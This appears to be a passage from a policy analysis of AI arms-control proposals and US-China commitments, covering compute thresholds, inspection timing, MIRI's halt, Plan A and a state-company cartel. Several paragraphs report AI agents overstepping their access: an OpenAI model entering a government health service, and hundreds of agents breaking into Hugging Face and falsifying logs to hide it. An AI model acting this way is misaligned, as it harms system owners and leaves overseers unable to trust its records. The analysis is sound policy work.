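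A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore have missed some of the most capable models of the year. MIRI's limit is 100 times lower, but better algorithms would erode that too. Estimates of how fast vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given capability in pretraining, the first stage of training, fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes the later stages of training, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. If progress continued at each of these rates, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one of today's runs of 10<sup>26</sup> after the following times:

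| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> operations do the work of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms and allows members to change the limits later. Research bans might slow the erosion considerably, but they are much harder to verify than chip counts.

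OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring a model's pretraining loss instead, which is how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that later training can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 against 149).

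Kaplan would combine checks such as tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. According to a second IT之家 report, Anthropic has backed a lower regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations since June 2026.

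These proposals concern companies and their regulators, and they would be harder to apply between states. All the checks except the threshold need access to a laboratory's models or records. As algorithms matter more, inspectors have to spend less time counting chips and more time studying the research itself, where the danger of exposing secrets is greatest. An American company might accept a resident auditor from an American non-profit, but it would be far more reluctant to admit a Chinese government inspector.

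### One month to spare

Inspection has to reveal cheating early enough for other states to respond, but it does not have to prevent it. Suppose a state that breaks out of an agreement needs six months to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors notice after two months, and the other states need three more to agree on the evidence and either restart their own programmes or stop the cheating state, they have a margin of one month.

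| Change | Months to a decisive lead | Months to detect | Months to respond | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The cheat steals a model that saves it two months | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| It keeps inspectors out for six weeks | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Other governments argue about the evidence for two more months | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| They keep programmes that can restart two months sooner | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

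Better algorithms can eliminate the margin even while everyone complies. Suppose that computing takes up three of the six months a cheating party needs. Inspectors can catch it in time only if it needs more than five months in total, so the margin disappears once computing takes two months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, this happens in less than three months. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to 50% a year, it would take one year. The parties would have to tighten the limits or respond faster before then.

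An average detection time can also mislead. If inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering a breach each month, they take two months on average, but there is a 12.5% chance that they will not have found it after three months. By then, a response that takes three months would be too late. To reduce that 12.5% chance to 1%, inspectors would need about a 78% chance of discovery each month.

Automatic penalties would speed up the response, but a false alarm could trigger them. States could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on first steps that are quick and easy to reverse. Within days of a warning, the suspected state might have to admit extra inspectors and accept a halt to chip deliveries, while the other states prepared to restart their programmes. States could save the more damaging penalties for a confirmed breach or a refusal to let inspectors in.

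### MIRI's halt and Kokotajlo's slowdown

MIRI's draft and Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario led by Kokotajlo, both start with the United States and China. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would halt AI development until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Plan A, as 80,000 Hours describes it, would instead slow development and make it more open for a decade, with superintelligence arriving around 2040.

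| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>; no research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspection | No rapid "intelligence explosion" through automated AI research; tradable caps on computing growth |
| Inspection | States gather chips into monitored sites, interview researchers and use their own intelligence agencies | Developers publish their architectures and training methods, while data centres that serve customers stay private |
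| Stages | The parties build up step by step to a full halt, and can revise the limits | The United States regulates at home and invites China to match it; others join later; development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts |
| Penalties | Sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of a dangerous project | Destruction of computing capacity built since the deal |
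| Exit | The halt ends once superintelligence can be safe; a state that left early would probably face the same pressure as an outsider | Both sides lose their new capacity, so any race restarts from roughly where it was before |

Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. They concede that under their agreement, people would forgo useful AI, some sensitive information would leak and the United States would lose its lead. They also estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

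Plan A is meant to avoid the danger of inspection by leaving fewer research secrets to expose. If every frontier laboratory publishes its methods, an inspector cannot steal much by visiting. But the leader has to give up most of its technical advantage, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit because it lets other companies and countries catch up. Because the methods are shared, a state leaving the deal would also begin with the best ones available.

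Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This holds while the open projects are advancing. Under MIRI's halt or during Plan A's pause, they would have stopped, and a secret project could overtake them much more easily. Both designs therefore need their best inspections when development has fully stopped.

Plan A's penalty addresses the growth in chips. In the timing example, ten times as many chips would cut the three months of computing to about nine days, so the cheat would need only 3.3 months in all. If inspectors took two months to notice, 1.3 months would remain to respond. Destroying the new data centres within that time would restore much of the lost margin, but would not erase what the cheat had already learned.

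To make this possible, each state would either give its rival a switch that could disable its new data centres, or build them in third countries. In one version, the United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, so either could destroy the other's sites without bombing the other's territory. These arrangements resemble the escrow and automatic losses that Patell and Guest propose, and share their weaknesses. A government could also use the switches as the first move in an attack.

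Neither design looks close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The Plan A team gives something like its plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states can control AI itself, so they aim instead to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They propose an "AI cartel," in which a small group of leading states and companies would set common standards and impose stricter terms on outsiders. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run it on special chips or separate networks, and make its decisions easier for people to trace. Auditors would check that these features were present and working.

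They point out that policy has created such differences before. American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles were at first launched in similar ways. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them and kept launching satellites from above ground, so each could tell the other's missiles from its space rockets.

Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Certified timber sells at a higher price, and some large retailers buy nothing else. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it faced losses of up to $600 million a year if member states shut it out of their markets. In the Kimberley Process, which keeps conflict diamonds out of trade, governments run customs checks that companies could not. Governments could similarly buy AI only from companies that comply.

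The main weakness of a watermark is that it identifies only systems whose owners want to comply. An army could secretly use a civilian model, which would look innocent because it had no mark. Audits could reduce this risk, but they could again expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if a cheat could not hide its advantage for long or gain much from it. They assume that the first state to reach AGI would not gain a large enough lead to eliminate its adversaries. Their proposal therefore offers little to a government that fears such a lead, although it could reduce suspicion in ordinary military competition.

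### What holds each design together

| Tool | MIRI's draft | Plan A | AI cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early offer | A halt before chips spread and monitoring gets harder | American limits first, with an invitation to China | Standards before armed forces build AI into most of their weapons |
| Continuing benefits | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Shared research and fast economic growth | Government contracts, export markets and military technology |
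| Self-binding | Chips in monitored sites | Switches in a rival's hands and data centres abroad | Marks and separate hardware for members' own military AI |
| Coercion | Sanctions and disruption | Destruction of new data centres | Exclusion from technology and markets |

Plan A's first step is the easiest to test. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so American limits would slow China even before it agreed to anything. A cautious government could limit its own companies for a fixed period and extend the limits only if China matched them. If Chinese companies kept advancing at the same rate, the government would learn that Kokotajlo was wrong while it could still change course.

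The coercion in MIRI's draft would work best against smaller countries. Washington and Beijing together could cut off almost any country's supply of advanced chips, but would find it much harder to punish each other. Sanctions between them would hurt both economies, and disrupting a nuclear power's AI project carries the dangers of mutual sabotage discussed earlier. If either of them cheats, the main penalty is that the other will resume its own programme. But the chips and researchers that make this threat believable would also help a state break out of the agreement faster, so negotiators would have to decide how many each side may keep.

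## Judging the commitments the United States and China have made

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. Since 2024, their leaders have made narrower promises to keep people in charge of certain military decisions, to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. One can judge each promise by asking exactly what the two sides promised, whether they wrote it down, what a government would lose by breaking it, whether the other side could detect the breach, and whether the promise limits AI development.

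### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the promise in their published accounts of the meeting, but set no penalty for breaking it and no way to check compliance. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, treats the agreement as the forerunner of a broader understanding two years later.

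Both leaders gave up very little by making the promise. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. An aggressive leader would want personal control of nuclear weapons at least as much as a peaceful one, so the promise is not the kind of concession that builds trust in Kydd's model.

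The promise could still ease the fear that a rival's computers might launch missiles in response to a false alarm. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, and engineers could turn a program that advises officers into one that gives orders without any change visible from outside. Even if both governments kept the promise, an officer with a few minutes to decide might simply approve whatever the computer recommended. The promise also covers only one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop any system they like.

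### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides left chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead a new AI dialogue and had already held its first session. They agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed both steps when they met in Washington that week.

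Each government put the agreement in writing, but they named its subject differently. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference may never matter, but in a dispute an official could argue that the arrangement covered only systems far more advanced than the one that had caused the trouble.

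The larger gap is in how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert.

Analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson wanted any incident that affected nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

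A recent accident shows how far apart these thresholds are. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion into a Chinese system would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would give more warning, but each government would have to disclose its companies' embarrassing accidents more often.

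China seems to want firmer obligations than the United States has publicly proposed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese side of the talks. It lists a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Bessent's list, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was more general. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also wanted a direct way for them to alert each other.

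### What an alert could prove

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack.

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and officials in Beijing see a 40% chance that Washington ordered it. A message that only called the break-in an accident would change little, because an attacker would send the same message. Suppose instead that an alert must include technical evidence and help with shutting the agent down, so that Washington would send one after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. An alert would then lower the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 40% to about 7%.

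But if no alert came, the estimate would rise to about 86%. That increase would be justified only if Washington learned of nearly every accident, but an American company might not have reported the accident or might not know about it. If Washington heard about only half of accidents in time, silence should raise the Chinese estimate to just 52%. Officials in Beijing who overestimated how closely Washington follows its companies could therefore see bad faith when Washington simply hadn't known about an accident.

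This is a good reason to accept Triolo's argument that each country first needs to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The evidence may also be unreliable, because a government's own runaway agents might have forged the records it would use to prove its innocence. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

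The channel must also stay open during crises, when it would be most useful. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998, but China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *USA i Chiny uzgodniły program morskich grup roboczych na 2027 rok*. These talks on avoiding accidents thus stopped for about 20 months, just as the risk of a military clash had increased.

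The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. In September they extended their tariff truce only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks might stop too. But a government that wanted a trade deal would have a reason to keep attending. An incident channel would be more reliable if technical staff could use it even when ministers were not meeting.

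### What happened to the November round

The second round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any result, and it was unclear whether the officials had met.

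The two governments may have met privately or moved the date, so the silence does not prove that the dialogue has failed. But the deadline was one of the few parts of the September agreement that outsiders could check. If it passed without a meeting, neither government seems to have lost much as a result.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

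Bessent's statements, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), could describe three different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched unless a human is involved.

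Suppose a commander approves a three-day drone campaign, and AI then selects and attacks 400 targets without further human approval. The campaign satisfies Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation, but it breaks his first. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm every strike.

Chinese accounts are even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. If Chinese forces later used an autonomous weapon, Beijing could deny that Xi had accepted Bessent's terms.

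TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because the same drone can wait for an order or choose its own target, depending on its software, and neither country would show that software to the other.

Both armed forces also have reasons to let machines act with less human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Neither policy necessarily breaks the Shenzhen understanding, but both make it riskier to wait for a human decision in battle. Liao supports the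 understanding but warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless clear rules reserve some decisions for people.

The understanding has some value. By Bessent's account, it extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. If officials on both sides wrote down what counts as a major operation and how much human control it requires, each side would at least know what the other claimed to be doing.

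### Signals that point the other way

A government's promise to manage AI jointly is harder to believe when it also promises to win. Mint reports that weeks before the September agreement, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China. Before that summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts these approaches to governing AI.

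Days later, Trump sounded more open to limits. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details, said he would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins.

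Bessent said the administration wants to stay ahead because AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He saw no conflict between this and an agreement on military decisions. He may be right about particular uses of weapons, since a country can lead in AI and still require a human to approve an attack. His position is harder to reconcile with any future agreement to slow down. Trump thinks the United States is well ahead and still wants it to hurry, which suggests that fear of China is not his only motive.

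American chip policy supports the same conclusion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models, which gave them computing power they could not legally buy. China called the new controls "economic coercion".

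The United States still licenses sales of one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, and could threaten to stop them if China broke an agreement. But that threat gives Washington little leverage because, according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. He said they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind.

The American chip controls are the only measures discussed here that directly limit AI development, but the United States imposes them on China. It has not assured China that it would lift them if China complied with its wishes. The controls may also strengthen Chinese fears of falling permanently behind. An American official could reply that China is less likely to overtake the United States in secret if it has fewer chips. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on whether Chinese companies can replace the missing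 chips.

In October 2026 China proposed its own controls, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

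These rules would restrict what other countries receive from China but not what China may build. They could help both governments if they kept dangerous systems away from terrorists or unstable states. But they would do little to reassure Washington about China's plans. If they made Chinese companies more cautious about publishing new work, American analysts would find it harder to follow China's progress.

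### A first step, or close to the limit

Analysts disagree about how much more the two governments can achieve. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that present relations allow. He thinks cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

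Others think small agreements could lead to larger ones. Sisson did not predict a breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later work. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, thought the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

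They disagree less than it first appears. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. All of them could accept a working incident channel, but they differ over whether it would make a later limit on development more likely.

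So far, the evidence fits McGuire's view better. Eight weeks after the September summit, the public still did not know what counted as an incident, and the United States had tightened its chip controls. A broader promise about military AI followed in Shenzhen, but nobody wrote it down. The more hopeful view would gain support if the two governments published a threshold for incidents, named the staff at each end and ran a joint drill. None of these steps would require giving up any capability, and if the governments cannot manage them, they are unlikely to agree on inspections of data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

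### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction.

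States have not yet negotiated a text for the compact, so none can break it or lose anything by doing so. Its most useful part may be the independent checks, because neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen understanding includes any. Disclosure rules could also help many governments agree on what counts as an incident, and a channel with several members might keep working when Washington and Beijing are not speaking.

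Whether the compact would limit development depends on what "human control" means. If states only had to keep a person nominally in charge, companies could carry on as before. If the compact barred AI systems from designing their successors without human direction, it would restrict some of the research that most worries supporters of deterrence by sabotage. Trump would be harder to persuade to accept a stronger version because he opposes global regulation. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree.

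Britain has also not yet bound itself. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. If the law already required British laboratories to report incidents and accept outside checks, that would be better evidence that the government meant what it proposed, and other countries could see how such rules worked.

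### Grading the promises

The table classifies a promise as information if it mainly helps governments learn about each other, and as reassurance if it mainly expresses peaceful or responsible intentions. A binding limit would restrict what a government can do, or ensure that the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. None of the promises is binding in this sense, and none rules out using AI to gain lasting dominance over the other country.

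| Promise | Is it written? | What would a breach cost? | Could the other side tell? | Does it limit AI development? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, in both governments' accounts | Some reputation, if anyone found out | Hardly | No | Weak reassurance |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, in separate statements | Little, beyond possible friction in trade talks | Yes, if officials fail to meet | No | Information |
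| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, but without working details | Suspicion after an unreported accident | Only if it discovers the accident | No | Information, once it works |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | No | Very little, because the terms are easy to deny | Hardly | No | Very weak reassurance |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | No | Nothing, until someone defines them | No | Not yet | Very weak reassurance |
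| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Not yet | Nothing yet | Perhaps, through independent checks | Only if states define human control strictly | Information and reassurance, if states adopt it |
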